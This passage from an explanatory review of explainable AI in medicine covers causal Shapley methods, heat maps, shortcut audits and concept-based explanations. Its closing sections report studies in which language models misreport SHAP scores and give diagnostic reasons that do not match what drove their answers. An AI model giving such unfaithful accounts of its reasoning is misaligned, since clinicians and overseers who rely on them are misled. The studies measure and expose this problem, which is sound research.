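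Heskes and colleagues criticise asymmetric values for depending on the assumed order even when the supposed cause has no effect. For a patient with the invented disease that occurs with exactly one of joint pain and a rash, the output is 0.5 above average, and ordinary Shapley values give each symptom 0.25. If the user declares that joint pain comes before the rash, asymmetric values give joint pain 0 and the rash 0.5, even if neither symptom affects the other.

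### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the need for an expert's graph. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent when certain others are held fixed. The pattern of remaining links shows which way some of them point. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each effect. The method then multiplies each feature's contribution by its share of the total causal effect on the target, and rescales the results so that they add up to the output minus the average output.

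In a simulation of 1,000 people, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also led people to drink more coffee. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. In another simulation, diet and sleep affected cardiovascular risk only through body mass index. Sleep scored 0.32 with Kernel SHAP and 2.24 with Causal SHAP, against a reference value of 3.64. The reference values came from running SHAP on a reduced set of features, so they aren't an independent measure of the causal effects.

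The results on real patients are much weaker. Ng and colleagues gave a model its features one at a time, in the order each method ranked them, and measured how well it predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, the AUROC was 0.859 with Causal SHAP and 0.855 with Kernel SHAP. For colorectal cancer, both scored about 0.63. These differences are far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Features that predict well also score well on this test, whether or not they are causes.

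The diabetes example has a more basic problem. If the learned graph is correct, no feature affects diabetes, so calculating any causal weight means dividing zero by zero. But the PC algorithm couldn't determine whether sleep affects diabetes or diabetes affects sleep. Averaging over both possibilities would give sleep some causal weight and the other features none. For the woman with the large breakfast, rescaling would assign all of the −0.053 to sleep, even though her short night raised the output.

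### The price of causal knowledge

More data would not settle whether sleep affects diabetes or diabetes affects sleep, because either can produce identical records. Causal graphs that imply the same independences between variables are called Markov equivalent, and algorithms like PC can narrow the possibilities only to a group of such graphs. Choosing among them requires an experiment, knowledge of which event came first, or further assumptions, such as how the noise is distributed.

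An expert can supply some of this causal information. The software described in *shapr* (2025) has the user specify a partial ordering of the features for both causal and asymmetric Shapley values. For causal values, the user also specifies which groups of features share a hidden common cause. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal information cancels the benefit of their method, and they recommend having an expert check that information.

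Hidden common causes are an even harder problem. Both cc-Shapley and Causal SHAP assume there are none, but medical records rarely include everything that affects both a patient's measurements and the disease. In the simulated kidney disease, the hospital's records left out diabetes, so an algorithm using only those records could easily misidentify insulin as a cause.

Sani and colleagues use an algorithm called FCI, which allows for hidden common causes and leaves an arrow undecided when the data fit more than one interpretation. They applied it to a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with about 75% accuracy, to learn which of seven findings in the radiologists' reports affected the network's output. They knew in advance that the output could not affect the findings, because it cannot change what is in the image. Across 100 resamples of 239 images, the findings that most consistently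 appeared as causes or possible causes were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and infiltration (abnormal material in the lung). For these, the algorithm sometimes couldn't rule out a hidden common cause. These results concern what affects the network's output. Explaining the disease in the same way would be harder because the direction of the arrows would not be known in advance.

### Predicting under a stated treatment

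Some models answer a causal question directly by limiting it to one treatment. A hospital deciding whether to admit someone with pneumonia needs to know that patient's risk of death if treated at home and if admitted. Researchers can estimate the average outcome μ₁(x) for patients with features x who received the treatment, and μ₀(x) for similar patients who didn't. The estimated effect is then

effect for patients with features x = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

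Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, list the assumptions that make this difference causal:

- Consistency: a patient's recorded outcome is the one that the treatment they received would produce.
- Positivity: patients with any given features have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated.
- No unmeasured confounding: the recorded features include everything needed to make treated and untreated patients comparable.

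These assumptions are demanding, but they are more specific than a complete causal graph, and doctors can discuss whether they hold. In the pneumonia data, positivity is doubtful for patients with asthma, because too few of them may have stayed at home to show what would have happened without intensive care. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns each treatment by chance, which also removes confounding.

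The causal answer covers only the effect of the treatment. Brockschmidt and colleagues note that applying SHAP to a model of outcomes under treatment mainly identifies features associated with a good or bad prognosis, which may differ from those that predict who benefits. Age could rank first in a model of survival with chemotherapy because older patients die sooner with or without it. If age changed predicted survival by the same amount with and without chemotherapy, it would cancel out of the difference between the two predictions and would not help identify who should receive the drug.

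## Heat maps on medical images and the search for shortcuts

A pixel doesn't mean the same thing in every patient's image, the way glucose, breakfast and sleep do in every patient's record. The brightness value in row 200, column 150 of a chest X-ray may come from lung tissue in one patient and from a rib in another, depending on how each stood. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had to work around this when they tried a simple formula on X-rays. They ran each image through a neural network and gave the formula 1,024 of the network's internal measurements instead of the pixels.

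A ranking of pixels across all patients would mean very little, so most explanations of image models cover one image at a time. They usually take the form of a heat map (also called a saliency map), which overlays attribution scores on the image and shows the highest-scoring regions in the warmest colours.

A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the model detected there. If the map marks the heart, the model may have responded to the heart's size, its blurred outline or a pacemaker, and all three could produce similar maps. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that a heat map is "only a measurement". On this view, an explanation also needs a claim about what the model does with the marked region, and researchers should test that claim.

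### How Grad-CAM works

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced what is now one of the most common heat map methods in radiology. Its authors designed it for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers that detect increasingly complex patterns, from edges to whole shapes. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. In a network used by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, an X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels becomes 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 cells. Grad-CAM then works as follows:

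1. Run the model and record all the channels, along with the score for one finding, such as pneumonia.
2. For each cell of each channel, calculate the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each channel. This average is the channel's weight.
4. At each position, multiply every channel's value by its weight and add up the results.
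5. Replace negative totals with zero, enlarge the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, with wₖ for the weight of channel k and Aₖ(u, v) for its value at position (u, v),

heat at (u, v) = max(0, Σ wₖ Aₖ(u, v))

Suppose there are only two channels, with weights of 2 and −1. A position where their values are 3 and 1 gets a heat of 5. A position where they are 1 and 4 totals −2, which is set to 0. So an unmarked region can contain evidence against the finding or no evidence.

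The maps are also much coarser than they look. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) describes Grad-CAM grids of 14 by 14 cells stretched over X-rays of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell covers about 20,000 pixels, and the stretching produces the smooth edges in the finished picture.

Many networks calculate their score by averaging each channel and applying a linear formula to the averages. Chapagai and colleagues point out that for these networks, the totals from step 4 add up to the score, apart from a constant and a fixed scale. So the map spreads the score over the image and isn't independent evidence for it. A doctor who becomes more confident of pneumonia because the map has a bright red patch may be counting the same evidence twice, since only the location of the patch is new.

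### How integrated gradients works

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, scores individual pixels instead of coarse cells. It addresses a weakness of simple gradients, which can be zero for an important input. If a model is already certain of its answer, for example, a slightly brighter pixel may make no difference. The method therefore adds up the effects of a gradual change:

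1. Choose a baseline image that stands for the absence of information, often a completely black one.
2. Create a series of images that change evenly from the baseline to the patient's image.
3. For each image in the series, calculate the gradient of the output for every pixel.
4. Average each pixel's gradients over the series, and multiply the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the patient's image and its value in the baseline.

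With x for the patient's image and x′ for the baseline, the exact formula is

score of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

Suppose the output equals the brightness of a single pixel up to a brightness of 1 and stays at 1 after that. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is how much the output has risen from the baseline. The scores of all the pixels always add up to the total change in the output.

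Sarpong and Commey note that several different sets of mathematical requirements single out integrated gradients, but that each set assumes a particular class of methods and a path in advance. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and in a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) air collects around the lung. If a model detected the pneumothorax from that darkness, the heat map might barely highlight the dark area.

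### The COVID-19 audit

The main argument for heat maps is that they expose shortcuts. A shortcut is an association that appears in the training data but is not part of the disease itself, so a model that relies on it can fail elsewhere. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives the example of models that detect pneumothorax by relying on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. The review advises radiologists to treat a correct answer as an immediate warning if the model based it on the wrong part of the image.

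The best-known evidence for this argument is an audit of COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues published in 2021. Several groups had reported that their models detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many had taken their positive and negative images from different places. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering on the images, was then a perfect sign of the disease.

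They also built a second dataset from one region of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on new images from both. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the AUROC for each combination:

| Training data | Tested on the same sources | Tested on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
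| Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives 0.5, the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on X-rays from other hospitals. Nine other network designs and much simpler models had the same problem. The auditors checked whether the drop came from Spanish patients who had tested positive without any visible signs on their X-rays. The drop remained when they counted only patients whose radiologist had noted such signs.

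They then looked for the cause with heat maps, using a method related to integrated gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that label the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the shoulders.

The auditors also trained another kind of network to turn positive X-rays into convincing negative ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders.

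Finally, the auditors swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's output for the negative image, converted to a probability, rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image, it fell only from over 99.99% to about 99%, so the marker was not the model's only evidence. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, few if any changed the output as much. Repeating the test on a random sample of X-rays confirmed that the models used the markers throughout the dataset.

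The heat maps helped identify what to test, but the drop in performance had already shown that something was wrong, and only exchanging the markers proved that they affected the output. According to DeGrave, several groups with similarly flawed data had earlier published heat maps for one to three X-rays each and reported no shortcuts. He recommends examining maps for a large sample of images, but found that doing this rigorously took a lot of work.

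### A watermark that every method marked

The side markers are bright letters on a dark background, so a heat map might mark them even if the model ignored them. In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues tested for this kind of error with photographs of cats and dogs. They placed a translucent watermark on some of the 9,600 photographs and created three versions of the training data:

- Informative: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
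- Uninformative: half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- Absent: no image had it.

They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on all three. The average AUROC was as follows:

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
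| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The top row shows that networks trained with the informative watermark used it as a shortcut. They did best when the watermark was still associated with dogs, and their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer was. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark did equally well on all three tests. A heat map method that detects shortcuts should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly for the first group of networks than for the second.

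The researchers applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks. For each image, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark area by the average importance of all pixels. The ratio was about 1 when the image had no watermark and about 2 when it had one, regardless of the network's training data. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%. The methods assigned the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

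A simple edge-detecting filter that uses no network produced similar maps. In another test, the researchers reversed the coding of brightness so that dark pixels had high numbers. The pictures looked the same and the networks were as accurate as before, but three of the five methods now tended to give the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present. For integrated gradients, the formula suggests that this happened because the baseline was an image of zeros. The method therefore multiplied each average gradient by the pixel's own value, and reversing the coding made the watermark's values low.

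The researchers found similar results in a second experiment with photographs of animals and vehicles. This time the shortcut was the overall lightness of the image, and relying on it cut the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.64. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter images, regardless of how the network had been trained.

Even if every heat map was faithful to its network, the maps could not show a developer which networks had learned the shortcut. The maps may well have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked images, so the watermark did affect their outputs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark may have used its pixels to subtract it from the picture, which would make it a suppressor.

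A stronger objection is that the researchers ignored whether each pixel raised or lowered the output. A shortcut should push the output consistently towards "dog", so scores that kept their signs might have distinguished the networks better. The study also used only one basic network design and each method's default settings.

Clark and colleagues used no medical images and did not test Grad-CAM, so their percentages may not apply to radiology. But one of their five methods is closely related to the one used in the COVID-19 audit, and X-rays contain many conspicuous objects, such as letters, tubes and pacemakers. If a heat map marks one of these, the right response is to test whether the model relies on it. A map that marks a tumour needs the same test. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so the map may mark them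 for that reason even if the model did not use them.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can exploit cues that people can't easily see. In the COVID-19 audit, a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam were both associated with COVID-19 in the data. Networks trained to recognise either one from an X-ray had an AUROC of about 0.95 or more, even at other hospitals. Such information is spread over the whole image, so a heat map has no particular region to mark.

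### Checks with random weights

An older check tests whether a heat map depends on the trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that hardly changes can't show what the network learned. The researchers also proposed comparing a normal network's heat maps with those from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods insensitive to the model included guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM to produce sharper pictures.

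These results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-weights test on pictures designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. A method may therefore fail the test on ordinary photographs partly because they contain one obvious object that any map would mark.

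Chapagai and colleagues ran the randomisation test on chest X-rays, and Grad-CAM passed. After they randomised the final layer of each of their two networks, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for one network and −0.13 for the other. This shows that the maps depend on what the networks learned, but not that a doctor can use them to tell a good prediction from a bad one.

### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' markings

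The most common test of a medical heat map is whether it marks the same area as a radiologist. Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and three others did the same task for a human comparison. The researchers measured overlap, which is the area that both outlines cover divided by the area that either covers. They also measured the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map, or the single point chosen by a radiologist, falls inside the reference outline.

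Grad-CAM did best among the seven methods, but its average overlap was 27% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76% lower. But its overlap was significantly better than the radiologists' for two findings, one of which was consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

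A high AUROC didn't guarantee a good heat map. The model detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97, but the map's hottest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues explain why such a result is hard to interpret. Like the ReX map that marked a patient's eyeball, the heat map may correctly show that the model relied on something else in the image. But if the model did use the device, the map is wrong, and a hospital that trusted it would reject a good model.

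More recent results vary widely. On Stanford X-rays from the same collection, Chapagai and colleagues found a Grad-CAM hit rate of 58% for a convolutional network and 38% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, compared with 89% for radiologists. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a Grad-CAM hit rate of 91% and an average overlap of 0.72 on 912 CT images. That overlap equals the radiologists' best result for any finding in the earlier study. Lung tumours on CT may be easier to locate than the more diffuse findings on chest X-rays. The few lesions that the CT maps missed were mostly very small or faint.

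A heat map can also match experts' markings without being faithful to the model. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarises a study of four methods on 220,026 small images from a benchmark for detecting cancer in lymph nodes. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, agreed best with pathologists' markings, with an overlap of 0.52. SHAP did best on faithfulness, measured by how the output changes when the highest-scoring parts of the image are altered. Yesil Science concludes that developers can't have both agreement and faithfulness in one tool, which is more than a single benchmark can establish. But given this result, choosing the map that looks most convincing to a pathologist may mean choosing a less accurate account of the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* likewise warns radiologists not to settle a disagreement between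 methods by picking the map that matches their intuition.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a doctor can use a heat map to tell that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained their two networks at one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the network and the site, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the surrounding parts of the image, and checked whether the maps for false alarms were less concentrated there.

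The concentration of a heat map mostly did not show whether the network's flag was correct. For the convolutional network at the original hospital, concentration separated correct flags from false alarms no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.65 for the network's own confidence. Adding concentration to a warning system based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi it made the system worse for this network, because more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the original hospital but fewer in Hanoi. The researchers explain that a confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so its map looks as sensible as a correct one. They tested only this property of the maps, and others might work better.

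### More direct tests for shortcuts

Auditors can test a model at other hospitals without first guessing which shortcut it has learned. In the COVID-19 audit, this kind of test revealed a problem before the auditors used heat maps. But it will miss a shortcut that also works at the other hospitals. In both COVID-19 datasets, for example, a higher proportion of men than women had the disease, and patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from the others. A model could use either fact and still do well on the external test. DeGrave concludes that good results at a new hospital are not enough to show that a model uses signs of disease.

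Editing the suspected feature is a more specific test, because everything else in the image stays the same. DeGrave describes a study of a skin cancer system approved in Europe, in which investigators compared its outputs before and after they drew on patients' skin with purple surgical ink. The outputs changed, so the system was relying partly on the ink. *RoentMod* (2025) looks for shortcuts using a model that generates altered chest X-rays, so it can change features that can't be cut and pasted. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses attribution maps to select regions, then intervenes on them to see whether the model's performance changes.

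Editing an image can test only a feature that someone already suspects, and heat maps can suggest which features to suspect. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines maps from many images and reports finding a shortcut that had little effect on accuracy, so an ordinary performance test might have missed it. Knowing how the data were collected can also help identify suspect features. Anyone who knew that the positive X-rays came from publications could have suspected the lettering without a heat map.

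Researchers can also test the data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. DeGrave cites a study in which COVID-19 models remained highly accurate when they received only the borders of the X-rays, where there are no lungs. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses models that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If such a model can separate the positive from the negative images, the shortcut is present in the data. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

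Removing one shortcut may not help if the data contain others. When the COVID-19 auditors cropped the X-rays to remove the lettering and retrained their models, performance at other hospitals did not improve, probably because the models relied on other differences between the sources instead. The auditors got better results by training a model on positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish hospitals and period, even with about a twentieth as many images. Its AUROC on the outside dataset was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the model trained on the larger collection.

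## Turning scores into terms a person can use

A heat map marks pixels, but the viewer has to name what they show. Scores for a table of measurements can be similarly hard to interpret. A wearable device may supply many readings a night, and a separate score for each doesn't help much if the patient thinks in terms such as "poor sleep" or "diet". Developers can add up the scores of related readings, look for named concepts inside the model or build them in, or have a language model turn the scores into prose. Any of these methods can produce a phrase that sounds sensible but doesn't match what the model depends on.

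### Adding up related scores

Suppose that in the diabetes example, the single sleep entry is replaced with a watch's record of hours in light, deep and REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams). The woman who ate 110 grams of carbohydrate slept 5.5 hours: 3.5 light, 0.9 deep and 1.1 REM. The time in each stage is 0.46 hours below average.

Two invented models treat glucose and breakfast exactly as before. Model A gives every hour of sleep the old weight of −0.0327, whatever the stage. Model B has a weight of +0.03 for light sleep and −0.128 for deep sleep, and ignores REM sleep. The interventional SHAP shares are:

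| Reading | Share in model A | Share in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Light sleep | +0.015 | −0.014 |
| Deep sleep | +0.015 | +0.059 |
| REM sleep | +0.015 | 0 |
| Sleep (total) | +0.045 | +0.045 |

Shapley values are additive, so the three shares have a meaningful total. Both models give her an output of 0.097, and both sets of scores support the sentence "short sleep raised your predicted risk by 4.5 percentage points". The total doesn't show that her shortage of light sleep lowered the output in model B. If the scores in a group cancelled completely, the total would be zero and the group would look irrelevant.

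Other importance scores can't simply be added. When the two identical glucose columns each have half the weight, their permutation scores add up to 0.108, but shuffling both columns together raises the error by 0.216. To score a group by permutation, one has to shuffle its columns together.

Even Shapley values depend on whether readings are grouped before or after the calculation. Suppose an alarm sounds only if deep sleep, time awake at night and glucose are all abnormal, and the reference patient has three normal readings. When the alarm sounds, each reading gets a third of the credit, so the two sleep readings add up to two thirds. But if the developers treat sleep as a single feature from the start, sleep and glucose get half each. Splitting a concept into more readings can therefore make it look more important.

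### Testing a summary by changing what it names

In both models, total sleep could easily correlate with the output because people who sleep longer may also get more deep sleep, so the correlation doesn't show that the output depends on total sleep. A stricter test is to change the quantity named in the summary, in every way the underlying readings allow, and check whether the output changes as the summary implies.

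In model A, an extra hour of sleep lowers the output by 0.033, whether the hour is light, deep, REM or a mixture, so "sleep" passes. In model B, an extra hour of light sleep raises the output by 0.03, an extra hour of deep sleep lowers it by 0.128, and an extra hour of REM sleep has no effect, so "sleep" fails, even though its score for this patient is the same in both models.

Researchers call the relationship that model A satisfies causal abstraction. If x stands for the detailed inputs, τ(x) for the summary, f for the model and g for a simpler rule that uses only the summary, the summary is exact when

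f(x) = g(τ(x)) for every record x

Any two records with the same summary then get the same output. The summary here includes glucose and breakfast, which stay as they are. The full theory also requires that changing a step in the simple account have the same result as changing the corresponding activity inside the model. For real models, the match is usually approximate. An auditor can sample different ways of adding an hour of sleep and report how widely the outputs vary.

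The original diabetes formula contains a summary that is more useful than the inputs it combines. The weight for breakfast is −0.4 times the weight for glucose, so the formula can be rewritten as

output = 0.15 + 0.01634(E − 91) − 0.0327(S − 6.88), where E = G − 0.4C

E is the blood sugar that the meal doesn't account for. The woman's E is 129 − 44 = 85, which is 6 below the population average and contributes −0.098 to the output. This equals the sum of her separate shares for glucose (+0.229) and breakfast (−0.327). The summary passes the test because raising the glucose entry by 10 units or lowering the breakfast entry by 25 grams raises E by 10, and either change raises the output by 0.163.

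A doctor could tell the patient that her blood sugar was normal for someone who had eaten such a large breakfast. Unlike separate scores for breakfast and glucose, this explanation doesn't suggest that large breakfasts protect against diabetes. But a developer who grouped the inputs by name, with breakfast under "diet" and glucose under "blood tests", would have missed it.

A summary that passes the test gives more than a correlational account of the model, but its account of the disease may still be only correlational, as with sleep in model A.

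### Named concepts in image models and patient records

Adding up pixel scores can give a total for a region of an image, but not for a concept such as "bleeding in the retina". In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which examines a network's internal activity:

1. Collect images that show the concept and images that don't.
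2. Run the network on both sets and record the activity in one of its layers.
3. Fit a linear formula that separates the two sets of recordings. Its weights define a direction in the layer that stands for the concept.
4. For each image of a given diagnosis, calculate whether the network's score for that diagnosis would rise if the activity moved slightly in this direction.

The result is the share of images for which the score would rise. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a network that graded diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, the method gave high importance to a type of lesion that specialists associate with the next grade up, and the network often graded mild cases too high.

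The third step shows only that the activity contains information about the concept. A network's activity could contain information about a patient's sex, for example, even if its output for pneumonia didn't depend on sex. The fourth step is closer to an intervention, because it estimates what a change would do to the output. But it considers only a tiny change inside the network, and the direction may include more than the concept. If the example images with lesions are also brighter, the direction will partly represent brightness. The scores for eye disease came from this calculation. Adding lesions to images or removing them would have been a more direct test.

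Methods that score concepts cover only the concepts someone asks about. Elshawi and Al-Mallah (2022), in *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality*, point out that these methods also need hand-labelled examples of every concept, and that the choice of concepts can bias the explanation. Their own method learns definitions that turn the vital signs, diagnoses and laboratory values in patient records into concepts such as hypertension, obesity and fitness, using feedback on whether the definitions match what clinicians mean. It then fits a simple model to imitate the original model on cases close to a single patient's, much as LIME does, but with concepts instead of raw features.

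With simulated feedback, the learned definitions matched the intended ones better than other techniques' definitions did. This is useful because the software should use a word like "fitness" in the same sense as the doctor. But it doesn't show that the original model depends on fitness. Showing that would require evidence that different changes to the records affect the predicted risk about equally when they improve fitness equally.

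Developers can also build a concept bottleneck model, in which one part estimates named concepts from the image and a second part must predict from those estimates alone. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can overwrite it and see how the grade changes. The researchers tested the concepts by intervention and found that replacing the models' estimates with the correct values made the grades more accurate.

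These models need training images with labelled concepts, and they lose any sign of disease that isn't on the list. A concept's name can also be misleading. The estimate for bone spurs is usually a number such as 0.73, not a yes or no, and the model can learn to encode other information from the image in the exact value. The final grade is then based on a number labelled "bone spurs" that also reflects other things in the image.

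### Turning scores into prose

Language models can turn a table of scores into a few readable paragraphs. The usual input is the patient's values, the highest-scoring features and their scores, and a description of what each feature means.

In *From Rules to Reports*, Festa, Della Porta and colleagues built a diabetes tool that starts from a rule instead of scores. In their example, the rule behind a correct prediction of diabetes was a glucose above 147.034 and a body mass index above 32.772. ChatGPT turned such conditions into phrases like "high blood sugar and weight". The phrase is easier to read, but the patient can't tell how high is too high, and "weight" leaves out height, which also affects body mass index.

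The developers had also instructed ChatGPT to avoid numbers and terms like "model". Without that word, a reader can easily mistake a statement about the program for one about the patient's body. Only the developers judged the wording, but they plan formal user studies.

Prose can also misreport the scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) used a language model to describe 100 predictions from five datasets, two of them about diabetes and stroke. Each text covered the four features with the largest SHAP values. The researchers deliberately started with the worst of four batches, in which about 30 of the 100 texts gave a wrong rank, direction or value for at least one feature. Their system then extracted the claims from each text, compared them with the score table and returned any errors for correction. The best version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5,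 left three faulty texts after two rewrites.

The errors tend to follow expectations. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on predictions about credit, education and employment. The share of features whose direction the models described correctly ranged from 71% for GPT-4o mini to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most common error was a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases.

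Some texts cited factors that the predictive model did not use. The instructions for the student data stated that the model did not use health, yet several language models still presented poor health as a cause of the prediction. Similar errors could occur in medicine, where there are strong expectations about what is healthy. For example, a language model might report the negative share for a large breakfast as positive because that sounds more sensible.

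Checking the text against the scores doesn't catch every problem. The sentence "Your 110-gram breakfast was the most important factor, and it lowered your risk of diabetes" would pass He and Martens' check because its rank, direction and value all match the interventional scores, but it is false about the disease. *How good is my story?* (2024) notes that language models also add assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP table. An example would be a biological reason why short sleep raises blood sugar.

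If the language model doesn't see the scores, its account may have little to do with the prediction. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, gave a small language model patients' data and their predicted risk of death in intensive care, but no SHAP values. They compared the factors it named with the three highest-scoring features, dividing the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. This overlap averaged 0.17, and half of the texts named none of the top three features.

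A version that worked in four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines, referred to guidelines far more often, but its overlap with the scores was only 0.08. The comparison covered just 14 patients, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, a written explanation can become more medically sound without describing the model more accurately.

Access to the scores helps a written explanation reflect the model. The clinical texts in *NEURON* (2026) drew on SHAP values and mentioned features that accounted for 94% of the total attribution. Readers may not notice whether a text has this connection. In a survey reported in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025), clinicians most often preferred free-text reasons that GPT-4 had written about another model's predictions.

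### Reasons that language models give for their own diagnoses

A diagnostic system built on a language model, such as MAI-DxO, can give its reasons in a doctor's terms, so there are no scores to translate. But those reasons are also output from the model, and they may not match what determined the diagnosis.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure the match by comparing how much each concept in a question affects the answer with how often the explanations mention it. For medical questions, they had a second language model remove one concept at a time, such as the patient's vital signs. They collected 50 answers to each version and calculated

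effect of a concept = D(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model chooses each answer as often as before. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and the rates of mention, so a perfect match scores 1. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error.

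One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. Claude almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

Two studies from 2026 removed findings that models had cited as reasons for their answers and checked whether the answers changed. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning. Blanking out the quotations one by one changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six other models on 150 questions.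 Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time, and removing a cited symptom changed it 19.2% of the time.

In one of their cases, one reason passes the test and another fails. GPT-4o mini read about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder), and chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding. It cited the unusual facial features and the heart defect as reasons. Removing the heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not.

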